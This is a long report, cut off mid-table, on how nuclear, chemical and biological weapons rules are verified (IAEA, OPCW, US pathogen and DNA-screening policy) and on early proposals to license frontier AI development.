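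After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. The council gave the IAEA and a new UN commission access to any site in the country, far more than the ordinary safeguards agreement allowed. That June, inspectors acting on foreign intelligence photographed trucks leaving a military base, and Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. The trucks carried parts of large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few analysts had expected another country to choose it. In September, a team of inspectors found documents about the weapons programme, and Iraqi guards held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days.

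Iraq had spent billions of dollars on the programme, and most later estimates put it within a few years of its first bomb.

The inspections at Tuwaitha had still been worthwhile. In 1995, after a senior Iraqi official defected, inspectors learned that Iraq had also started a crash effort after invading Kuwait in August 1990. It planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and build a single bomb before anyone noticed. Inspectors could never have found the enrichment plants by checking material accounts, but they would have found this diversion, though perhaps too late.

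### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed the agency's right to request special inspections of undeclared sites. Samples from a North Korean plant then showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and the agency asked to see two sites that it thought held waste from the process. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could not force entry to find out how much plutonium North Korea had not declared.

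The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997. The protocol made access to undeclared places more routine, so that requesting it would no longer amount to an accusation. A state that accepts the protocol has to describe much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. A state building a secret enrichment plant would carry out many of these activities, and under the protocol it has to either declare them or lie about them.

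Inspectors can visit any building on a declared nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else they name. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a neighbouring location or in some other way. The state may cover equipment or restrict routes to protect commercial and military secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

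To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a surface. A laboratory then looks for particles of uranium or plutonium far too small to see and measures their isotopes, which can reveal whether someone has enriched the uranium. Such particles are very hard to clean out of a building, but they do not always reveal who did the enriching. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuge equipment, and Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. Components that Pakistan later supplied for comparison supported this explanation for most of the particles.

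Inspectors also have to know where to wipe. Suppose a country has one hidden plant, that inspectors have a one in ten chance of choosing the right place to visit, and that samples from it would reveal the plant 95% of the time. Their chance of finding it is

0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%.

A perfect laboratory would raise this only to 10%, while information that doubled their chance of choosing the right place would raise it to 19%. The agency therefore gathers information about the whole country from trade records, satellite images, scientific papers and intelligence from other governments. It compares this information with the state's declarations and sends inspectors where the two do not match.

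Intelligence from rival governments can be selective or false, and Iran and Russia have long complained about the IAEA's use of it. The agency does check such intelligence, and in March 2003 it told the Security Council that documents the United States had passed on about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

If the agency finds no sign of diversion or hidden work, it can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it normally draws this conclusion only about the material the country declared. For 2023, it reached the wider conclusion for 74 of the 136 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol in force. The protocol is voluntary, and some countries with nuclear programmes, including Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, have declined to sign it.

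### Iran and the loss of access

In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA investigated, and Iran agreed to follow the Additional Protocol in late 2003 but stopped in 2006, when the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council then told Iran to halt certain nuclear work, imposed sanctions when it did not, and suspended them under a 2015 deal that limited Iran's programme.

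That deal also gave inspectors wider access, until the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran gradually stopped complying. In February 2021 Iran once again stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors had also found traces of uranium at several undeclared places, which Iran did not explain to the agency's satisfaction. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance over these traces. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined the attack.

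According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% before the attacks. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA aims to detect diversion of such material within one month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to verify the stock for 17 months.

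Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025 under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). In September the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. In November Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. But Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement, and declared it terminated after the board passed another critical resolution that month (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

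A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, but they did not go ahead at the bombed sites. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China, which can each veto Security Council action, voted against. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the board's November meeting were at the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged.

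Iran told the agency on 12 June 2025 about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors have never seen it. They were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that the agency has still not confirmed exactly where the plant is. Diplomats suspect that it is in a network of tunnels where Iran also stored its most highly enriched uranium. Satellite pictures show vehicles moving near the tunnels but cannot show what the vehicles carry.

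Iran's ambassador told the board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The four Western powers that proposed the resolution reply that Grossi sees no technical obstacle. Danger in some of the tunnels would not explain why Iran has also refused to send the agency an updated written account of its uranium.

Fear of another attack may explain Iran's secrecy better. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that in late November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not refuse to condemn the strikes and still demand inspections under threat of attack. A list of where the uranium is would be useful to anyone planning to bomb it. Iran is still bound by its legal duty, however, and the same secrecy would suit a government that wanted to build a weapon. The agency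 cannot tell which motive Iran has. It said in its November report that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

### The chemical treaty's ban and its lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. According to Wasil and colleagues, governments modelled the OPCW on the IAEA.

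In the first layer, the general purpose criterion bans any toxic chemical unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but a chemical weapon in a bomb.

Inspectors can't routinely check intentions at every factory that handles toxic chemicals, so the second layer is three lists, called schedules, that determine which chemicals a state must declare and which plants receive routine inspections. Schedule 1 covers weapons and closely related chemicals with few peaceful uses, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals with some industrial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large amounts. The OPCW also inspects many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

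In a typical year before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections, when nearly 5,000 sites were open to inspection. If it had chosen sites at random, a given plant would have had about a 60% chance of going ten years without a visit. In practice, inspectors visit Schedule 1 sites far more often, and most plants that make unlisted chemicals wait much longer. This is a sensible use of limited staff as long as the schedules list the most dangerous chemicals.

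The greatest achievement of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the destruction of the stockpiles that states declared. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in all, and OPCW inspectors verified their destruction. The United States destroyed the last of them in Kentucky in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. The inspections allowed a government that had decided to give up its weapons to prove that it had destroyed what it declared, but the Biological Weapons Convention provides no way to do this.

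The treaty allows challenge inspections to look for weapons that a state hides. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to within 12 hours. The inspected state can still remove evidence before inspectors enter, and can limit what they see to protect unrelated secrets.

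Challenge inspection is, on paper, the strongest inspection power in any of the three treaties, but no state used it in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years. A government that asks for one publicly accuses another state and may have to reveal its intelligence. If inspectors then find nothing, the accused state looks innocent. States have preferred private talks, or OPCW investigations after someone has used a weapon. The threat of a challenge may still have deterred some cheating, though there would be no record of this, and the threat weakens each time nobody follows up a suspicion.

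### Salisbury and the missing entry

In March 2018 someone put a nerve agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain and lived in Salisbury, England. He, his daughter and a police officer became seriously ill. That summer a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

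The poison belonged to a group called Novichok, which Soviet scientists had developed in secret. One of them, Vil Mirzayanov, helped to expose the programme in 1992, the year negotiators finished the treaty, but the negotiators left these agents off the schedules. The attack was still illegal under the general purpose criterion. The omission affected inspection, because a laboratory that made a small amount and called it defensive research did not have to declare it under Schedule 1, whereas it would have had to declare an older nerve agent.

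The parties agreed in November 2019 to add these agents to Schedule 1, the first time they had added chemicals to the schedules. The change took effect the following June. They reached agreement 20 months after the attack but 27 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure. The delay was partly because some governments preferred not to discuss the agents openly, since others can learn from a public list which poisons are worth investigating. The general purpose criterion avoids this drawback of regulating by list.

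Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons five months before the attack. If Britain's account is right, the OPCW had correctly verified the destruction of everything Russia declared, but Russia had kept other chemical weapons that it did not declare.

### Syria's changing declaration

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries shipped most of them out during the civil war and helped to destroy them. The OPCW confirmed that the declared stock was gone by early 2016.

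Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to test it by interviewing Syrian officials, reading documents and taking samples. Some samples from places where Syria had not declared any chemical weapons contained traces of them. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration in reply, often explaining only what the inspectors had just found. Over ten years the team raised 26 issues and closed seven.

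Syrian forces also kept using chemical weapons. UN and OPCW investigators held the government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017 and for several attacks with chlorine, which the treaty does not list in its schedules. In April 2021 the treaty's parties suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, the first time they had done this to a member. Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria from stronger measures.

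President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, and the new authorities invited inspectors in. By the following spring, the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites might be connected with chemical weapons, compared with the 27 that Assad's government had declared. Some of these suspicions may prove wrong, but the OPCW could investigate them properly only after that government fell.

### The three regimes compared

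| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Uranium and plutonium, by weight | Declared weapons and certain listed chemicals | Nothing, though states exchange yearly reports on some laboratories and outbreaks |
| Who may look | IAEA inspectors at declared sites, and more widely where the Additional Protocol applies | OPCW inspectors at declared sites, or anywhere after a challenge request | No standing inspectorate |
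| What follows a violation | The IAEA's board reports it to the Security Council | The parties can suspend a state's rights and refer the case to the UN | Consultations or a complaint to the Security Council |
| How a major case came to light | Iraq: defeat in war, then intelligence and searches | Syria: attacks on civilians, then samples and interviews | Soviet Union: defectors |

Inspectors' access differs greatly between the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes, but violations are punished in much the same way. Serious cases in all three end up at the Security Council, where Russia could protect Syria and, with China, can now protect Iran. The council can act when its permanent members agree, as it did with the sanctions on Iran after 2006. Better inspections cannot produce that agreement, although clear evidence makes it more embarrassing for a government to defend the violator.

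Wasil and colleagues conclude from these cases that verification is essential, and their main evidence is the biological treaty. CBW Events reasonably argues, however, that biological weapons have not spread in the way many people feared, and that the treaty played a major part in this despite having no inspectors. The treaty's effect is hard to measure because many armies also found germs slow and difficult to control. A ban without inspection may hold fairly well while few governments want the weapon, but the Soviet case suggests that it does little to restrain a government that wants it.

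Inspectors were rarely the first to discover an undeclared weapons programme. North Korea was an exception, where inspectors' samples contradicted the government's account. The first solid information about the Soviet, Iraqi and Iranian programmes came from defectors, foreign intelligence and exiles, and inspectors then had to turn those tips into evidence other countries would accept. An authority that wants to find hidden work therefore needs both a safe way for insiders to report it and the right to visit the sites they name.

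## Pathogen rules move from lists to functions, 1975 to 2026

Most of the world's dangerous pathogens are in hospitals, universities and vaccine companies that have no weapons programme, and national rules govern what their laboratories may do. In the 1970s, US regulators matched precautions to a rough guess at each experiment's danger. They later built a strict licensing system around a list of named organisms. Since 2012 they have increasingly tried to regulate what an experiment could produce, whatever organism it starts from.

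### Precautions before the evidence

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg shelved the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest work of this kind.

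About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how the work could resume. They had almost no data on the danger, but they agreed that containment should "match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". Scientists would use physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

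The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this principle into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory, from an open bench to a sealed suite, and three grades of host bacteria. Nobody had measured the risks, so NIH estimated them using proxies, such as how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans. DNA from a closely related animal seemed more likely to carry a virus that infects people, so cloning random pieces of monkey DNA called for much stricter containment than cloning yeast DNA. NIH ruled out a few experiments, including work with the genes for the most powerful toxins.

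For the middle grade of bacteria, no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the added DNA going under test conditions. A litre of dense culture holds about 10¹² cells. If the laboratory let one cell in a million escape, the expected number of survivors would be

10¹² × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01.

Without the weakened bacteria, a million live cells would escape. As with the safety barriers in a reactor, the multiplication is valid only if the two kinds of containment fail independently.

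Evidence soon suggested that NIH had been too cautious. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become an epidemic pathogen. In a maximum-security laboratory, NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into such bacteria and found that the bacteria infected mice far less readily than the virus did. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

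NIH could move this fast because the guidelines were a condition of its grants, not a statute. But companies that took no NIH money could ignore them, unless they worked somewhere like Cambridge, Massachusetts, which made them compulsory.

Asilomar is a good precedent for starting with strict rules when ignorance is greatest and adjusting them later. But NIH was loosening the rules, as scientists wanted. Tightening them on a field already used to freedom would have been much harder. The Asilomar organisers also kept deliberate misuse off the agenda.

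The guidelines, with later amendments, are still in force and still apply only to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they don't cover a laboratory growing an unmodified pathogen. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and remove paperwork for low-risk work. The replacement would also require reports of any confirmed or possible laboratory infection, any escape that could endanger the community, and any incident at the two highest containment levels.

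### Licences for named germs

In 1995 an Ohio man with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by post, using a false letterhead. Owning the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents, and to control their transfer. A laboratory that already had a stock of a listed agent and never shipped it did not have to register.

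That gap closed after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and politicians in autumn 2001. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports 22 infections and five deaths, with another 32,000 people put on preventive antibiotics. A 2002 act extended the controls to anyone who possesses or uses a select agent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme with the Department of Agriculture.

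To register, a laboratory names an official responsible for compliance and lists its agents, its rooms and everyone with access. The FBI checks each person for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction or illegal drug use. A registration lasts up to three years. Inspectors visit before the programme grants or renews it, and may also come unannounced. If an agent goes missing or escapes containment, the laboratory must notify the programme immediately and send a written report within seven days. Since 2012, laboratories holding the agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties have had extra duties, including checking whether staff are reliable.

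*Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States* (Henkel, Miller and Weyant, 2012) reviewed 727 reports from 2004 to 2010. It found no confirmed theft, one confirmed loss (in shipment) and 11 laboratory infections, none of them fatal or passed to anyone else. In the late 2010s the programme received roughly 200 release reports a year. Most "releases" are possible exposures, such as a spill outside a safety cabinet, so the number of reports, as in aviation, does not measure the accident rate.

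The main study of the laws' cost is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010). It counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws passed. Some had feared that scientists would leave the field, but it grew and more institutions joined it. However, each paper cost two to five times as much in federal research money as before. Regulation probably explains only part of this increase, because funding rose rapidly after 2001 and the government spent some of it on secure laboratories that would take years to produce results.

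Background checks can miss dangerous insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher with legitimate access and no criminal record, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. Inspections have also missed serious failures. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that the Defense Department shipped live anthrax for years to laboratories in several states and abroad, and that officials discovered unlicensed laboratories by accident.

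### What a list leaves out

The great advantage of a list of organisms is that a laboratory can see clearly whether it needs a licence. But a list defines danger by species, so it can miss a new germ or a harmless one that someone has altered. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had added a gene to mousepox, a virus that does not infect people, in the hope of making mice infertile. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant and many that had been vaccinated. No list of human diseases would have singled out that experiment, and the scientists did not expect the result.

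Regulators can add entries to a list, but usually after the danger has become known. In 2021 the select agent programme added certain hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. A list can also cover too much. Some vaccine strains of listed germs are nearly harmless, and the programme has to exempt them one by one.

The Biological Weapons Convention avoids the problem by banning any agent held for a hostile purpose. That test doesn't help with laboratory safety, because the purpose of lab work is nearly always peaceful. In 2004, a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, instead proposed reviewing seven kinds of experiment because of what they might produce, such as a germ that spreads more easily or resists a vaccine. The government did little to put this into practice for the next seven years.

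### The bird flu dispute

Two NIH-funded teams made the issue urgent in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus hardly ever passed from person to person.

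Serious review began only when the papers reached the journals. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. Three months later, after seeing revised versions, it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Because the viruses already existed when the board stepped in, it could restrict only what was published about them.

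Supporters argued that the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Opponents doubted that surveillance was good enough to use the information and thought that an accident could be far worse than any benefit. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, tried to calculate the risk. Select agent reports implied about two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in high-containment laboratories. If an infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a global outbreak, the yearly risk for each laboratory was

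0.002 × 0.05 = 0.01% to 0.002 × 0.60 ≈ 0.1%.

That is one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Fouchier replied in 2015 that his laboratory had many additional safeguards and put the figure at less than once in 33 billion years. He was right that an average from other laboratories might overstate the risk from his own. But his estimate multiplied many small probabilities together, as reactor makers once did, and no laboratory's record could support such confidence. Even the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is alarming for an accident that could kill millions.

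### Predicting what an experiment will make

The government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern" in March 2012. It covered only experiments that used one of 15 agents and toxins and could have one of seven effects. This was a compromise between a list and a functional rule, and it kept the main weakness of lists, which is that they can leave out dangerous pathogens. The 15 did not include the virus that causes SARS, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003.

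In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It replaced the pause in December 2017 with a policy that named no organisms. A health department panel would review any project if scientists could "reasonably anticipate" that it would create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The panel saw only a handful of projects. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the department had never explained what "reasonably anticipate" meant, so officials could not apply the standard consistently.

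| US policy | What triggers review | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | One of 15 agents, with one of seven effects | The funding agency |
| 2014 | The same | The institution's committee, with the funder |
| 2017 | Any pathogen enhanced to pandemic potential | The funder, then a health department panel |
| 2024 | A longer list of agents and effects, or any pathogen enhanced to pandemic potential | The researcher, the institution and the funder |
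| 2026 | Any biological agent, with one of seven outcomes and serious consequences for society | The researcher, the institution, the funder and an independent federal body |

Expert judgement cannot remove the difficulty, because biologists often learn what an altered virus can do only by making it, which creates the hazard. A chemist, by contrast, can safely test a small sample of a suspect solvent.

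NIH's handling of one coronavirus grant shows how this can go wrong. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, was studying bat viruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided in advance that the work was not subject to special review, because nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected people. As a precaution, it told EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In one experiment, mice given an altered virus became sicker than those given the original. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, while EcoHealth said it had included the result in a 2018 report. NIH said these viruses were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic.

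Even good reviewers would flag many harmless projects. Suppose five of 1,000 proposals would produce something dangerous, and reviewers recognise four of them but wrongly flag 5% of the others. They would flag about 54 projects, about 50 of them harmless, and miss one dangerous project.

### The 2026 ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make a germ more harmful) and ordered a new policy within 120 days. The new policy came out in July 2026, nearly 11 months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies but does not change the select agent rules.

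By its own description, the policy moves from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, if the research could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct one. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven come from the Fink committee's report.

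Research that "could potentially" have such an outcome may still receive funding after review. The researcher must first state in writing whether the proposal falls into either category. If it might, a committee of at least five people at the institution helps analyse the risks and benefits and draw up a safety plan. The funding agency checks the researcher's answer and sends doubtful projects to a single independent body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. If work under way turns out to fall into the banned category, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

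Under this arrangement, the researcher makes the hardest judgement, knowing the experiment best but also needing the grant. The independent body may audit up to 25% of negative answers each year, and a false answer can lead to the loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The same penalty can apply to someone who fails to recognise an unexpected danger, so cautious scientists may avoid whole subjects.

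Under the policy, an outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no figure for that likelihood or for "substantial risk", so the boundary between review and prohibition is unclear. Read literally, the seven outcomes also cover much routine microbiology, so the policy relies mainly on the condition about serious harm to narrow its scope.

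虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too tight in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes it is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly. They remain suspended, which supports her concern about the policy's effect but does not show what anyone intended.

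The policy's timetable is also inconsistent. Agencies have 120 days to issue guidance in one passage, until 17 November 2026, and 180 days in another, until 16 January 2027. The suspension of potentially dangerous work continues until agencies have issued the guidance and the review system exists. Laboratories that receive no federal money do not have to comply, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take legislation. Purely computational research is also generally exempt, although the White House will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

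### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

A government that cannot inspect every experiment can still monitor what laboratories buy. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA online from companies that make it to specification. Screening these orders is a form of monitoring that can catch customers who have never applied for a grant or a licence.

The supplier checks that the customer is a real person with a legitimate reason for the order. Software also compares the requested sequence with those known to come from dangerous germs or toxins. If it finds a worrying match, a specialist can review the order, ask the customer about it, refuse it or alert the authorities.

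*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces nucleic acid screening to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. By the mid-2000s, private developers had screening software ready for voluntary use. In 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended customer and sequence checks but did not require them. A 2024 framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen. Executive Order 14292 then called for replacing the framework, and the next policy took 18 months.

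Screening has also moved from names to functions, with less success. Under the 2024 framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a sequence initially counted as worrying if its closest match came from an organism on the select agent list or, for foreign orders, an export control list. HHS (2023) had already said that screening should eventually cover any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. That is a better standard, but scientists do not know the function of every gene, and screening software still needs a list of sequences to search for. A functional rule makes that list longer, and someone must keep it up to date.

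The White House issued the current policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with approved software, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will approve and test the software and maintain the definition of a worrying sequence. New benchtop machines must not run any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

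The new policy has much stronger enforcement than the 2024 framework. Flagged orders go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A violation can end a researcher's funding immediately and bar them from further funding for up to five years, and it may count against their whole institution. But the duties take effect in stages and don't fully apply until October 2027.

Private laboratories can still buy from anyone. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Firms that screen now compete with firms that don't, which helps explain why large DNA companies want a law covering the whole market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter calling for such a law, signed by leaders of DNA manufacturers and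 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Bills are pending in both houses of Congress.

王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026) reports that the biologist Drew Endy welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will receive enough money for the work. Gronvall notes that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use. NIST does have a test dataset, and Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* describes how developers have compared their tools on it.

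Such tests need repeating as biology changes. Hindustan Times reported that a study published in *Science* in October 2025 found a gap in suppliers' screening software, and that screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared.

European governments already regulate some genetic material from listed organisms. The EU requires a licence to export it outside the bloc, and a British anti-terrorism act of 2001 requires laboratories to notify the government if they hold it. Neither law requires DNA suppliers to screen orders. Britain's screening guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its Biotech Act in December 2025, but it has no legal force until the European Parliament and member governments adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US requirements could spread screening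 sooner, because foreign suppliers will want access to American customers.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set an ambitious goal for 2030 that still allows for some suppliers not taking part. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify worrying sequences in realistic tests. They also want public information to remain vague enough that an attacker cannot tell which suppliers are lax. That rules out the company-by-company disclosure the US government uses for toxic chemicals, so pressure on a careless DNA supplier has to come from a regulator that can see the test results.

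## AI licensing proposals and computing thresholds, 2023 to 2026

A US laboratory needs a licence to hold anthrax, and a power company needs one to run a reactor. AI developers needed no such licence when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to AIwire (2023), he suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. Drafters of such a law have to decide what developers would need permission for and how to identify in advance the models dangerous enough to require it. Most have used training compute to identify these models, although its link to danger has weakened since 2023.

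### The case made in 2023

AI experts disagreed about Altman's suggestion. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who testified at the same hearing, wanted a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that the licensing plan was not ready.

That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out the argument at length. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper gave three reasons why frontier AI might need special rules: dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and copies of a model can spread quickly. A licence lets the regulator step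 in before a developer breaks a rule, rather than fining it afterwards.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens disproportionate to the danger. Their argument therefore supported preparing a licensing system more than starting one immediately.

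On 8 September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation (Inside Privacy, 2023). It would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition (Office of Senator Blumenthal). To get a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, controlling its data and reporting incidents. The oversight body would have been able to audit applicants.

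The senators' proposal named GPT-4, so it covered a model already on the market. It also put two very different hazards under one licence. A police force can misuse a simple facial recognition system that poses no danger of mass casualties, and a regulator would need different skills to assess such a system.

Altman later became less enthusiastic about licensing. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

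### What needs the licence

A government could license the developer, the training run, the release of the model or the data centre that does the computing. The regulator would check something different in each case.

| Who or what needs permission | What the regulator can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Security, staff vetting and safety procedures | A bad decision about one model between reviews |
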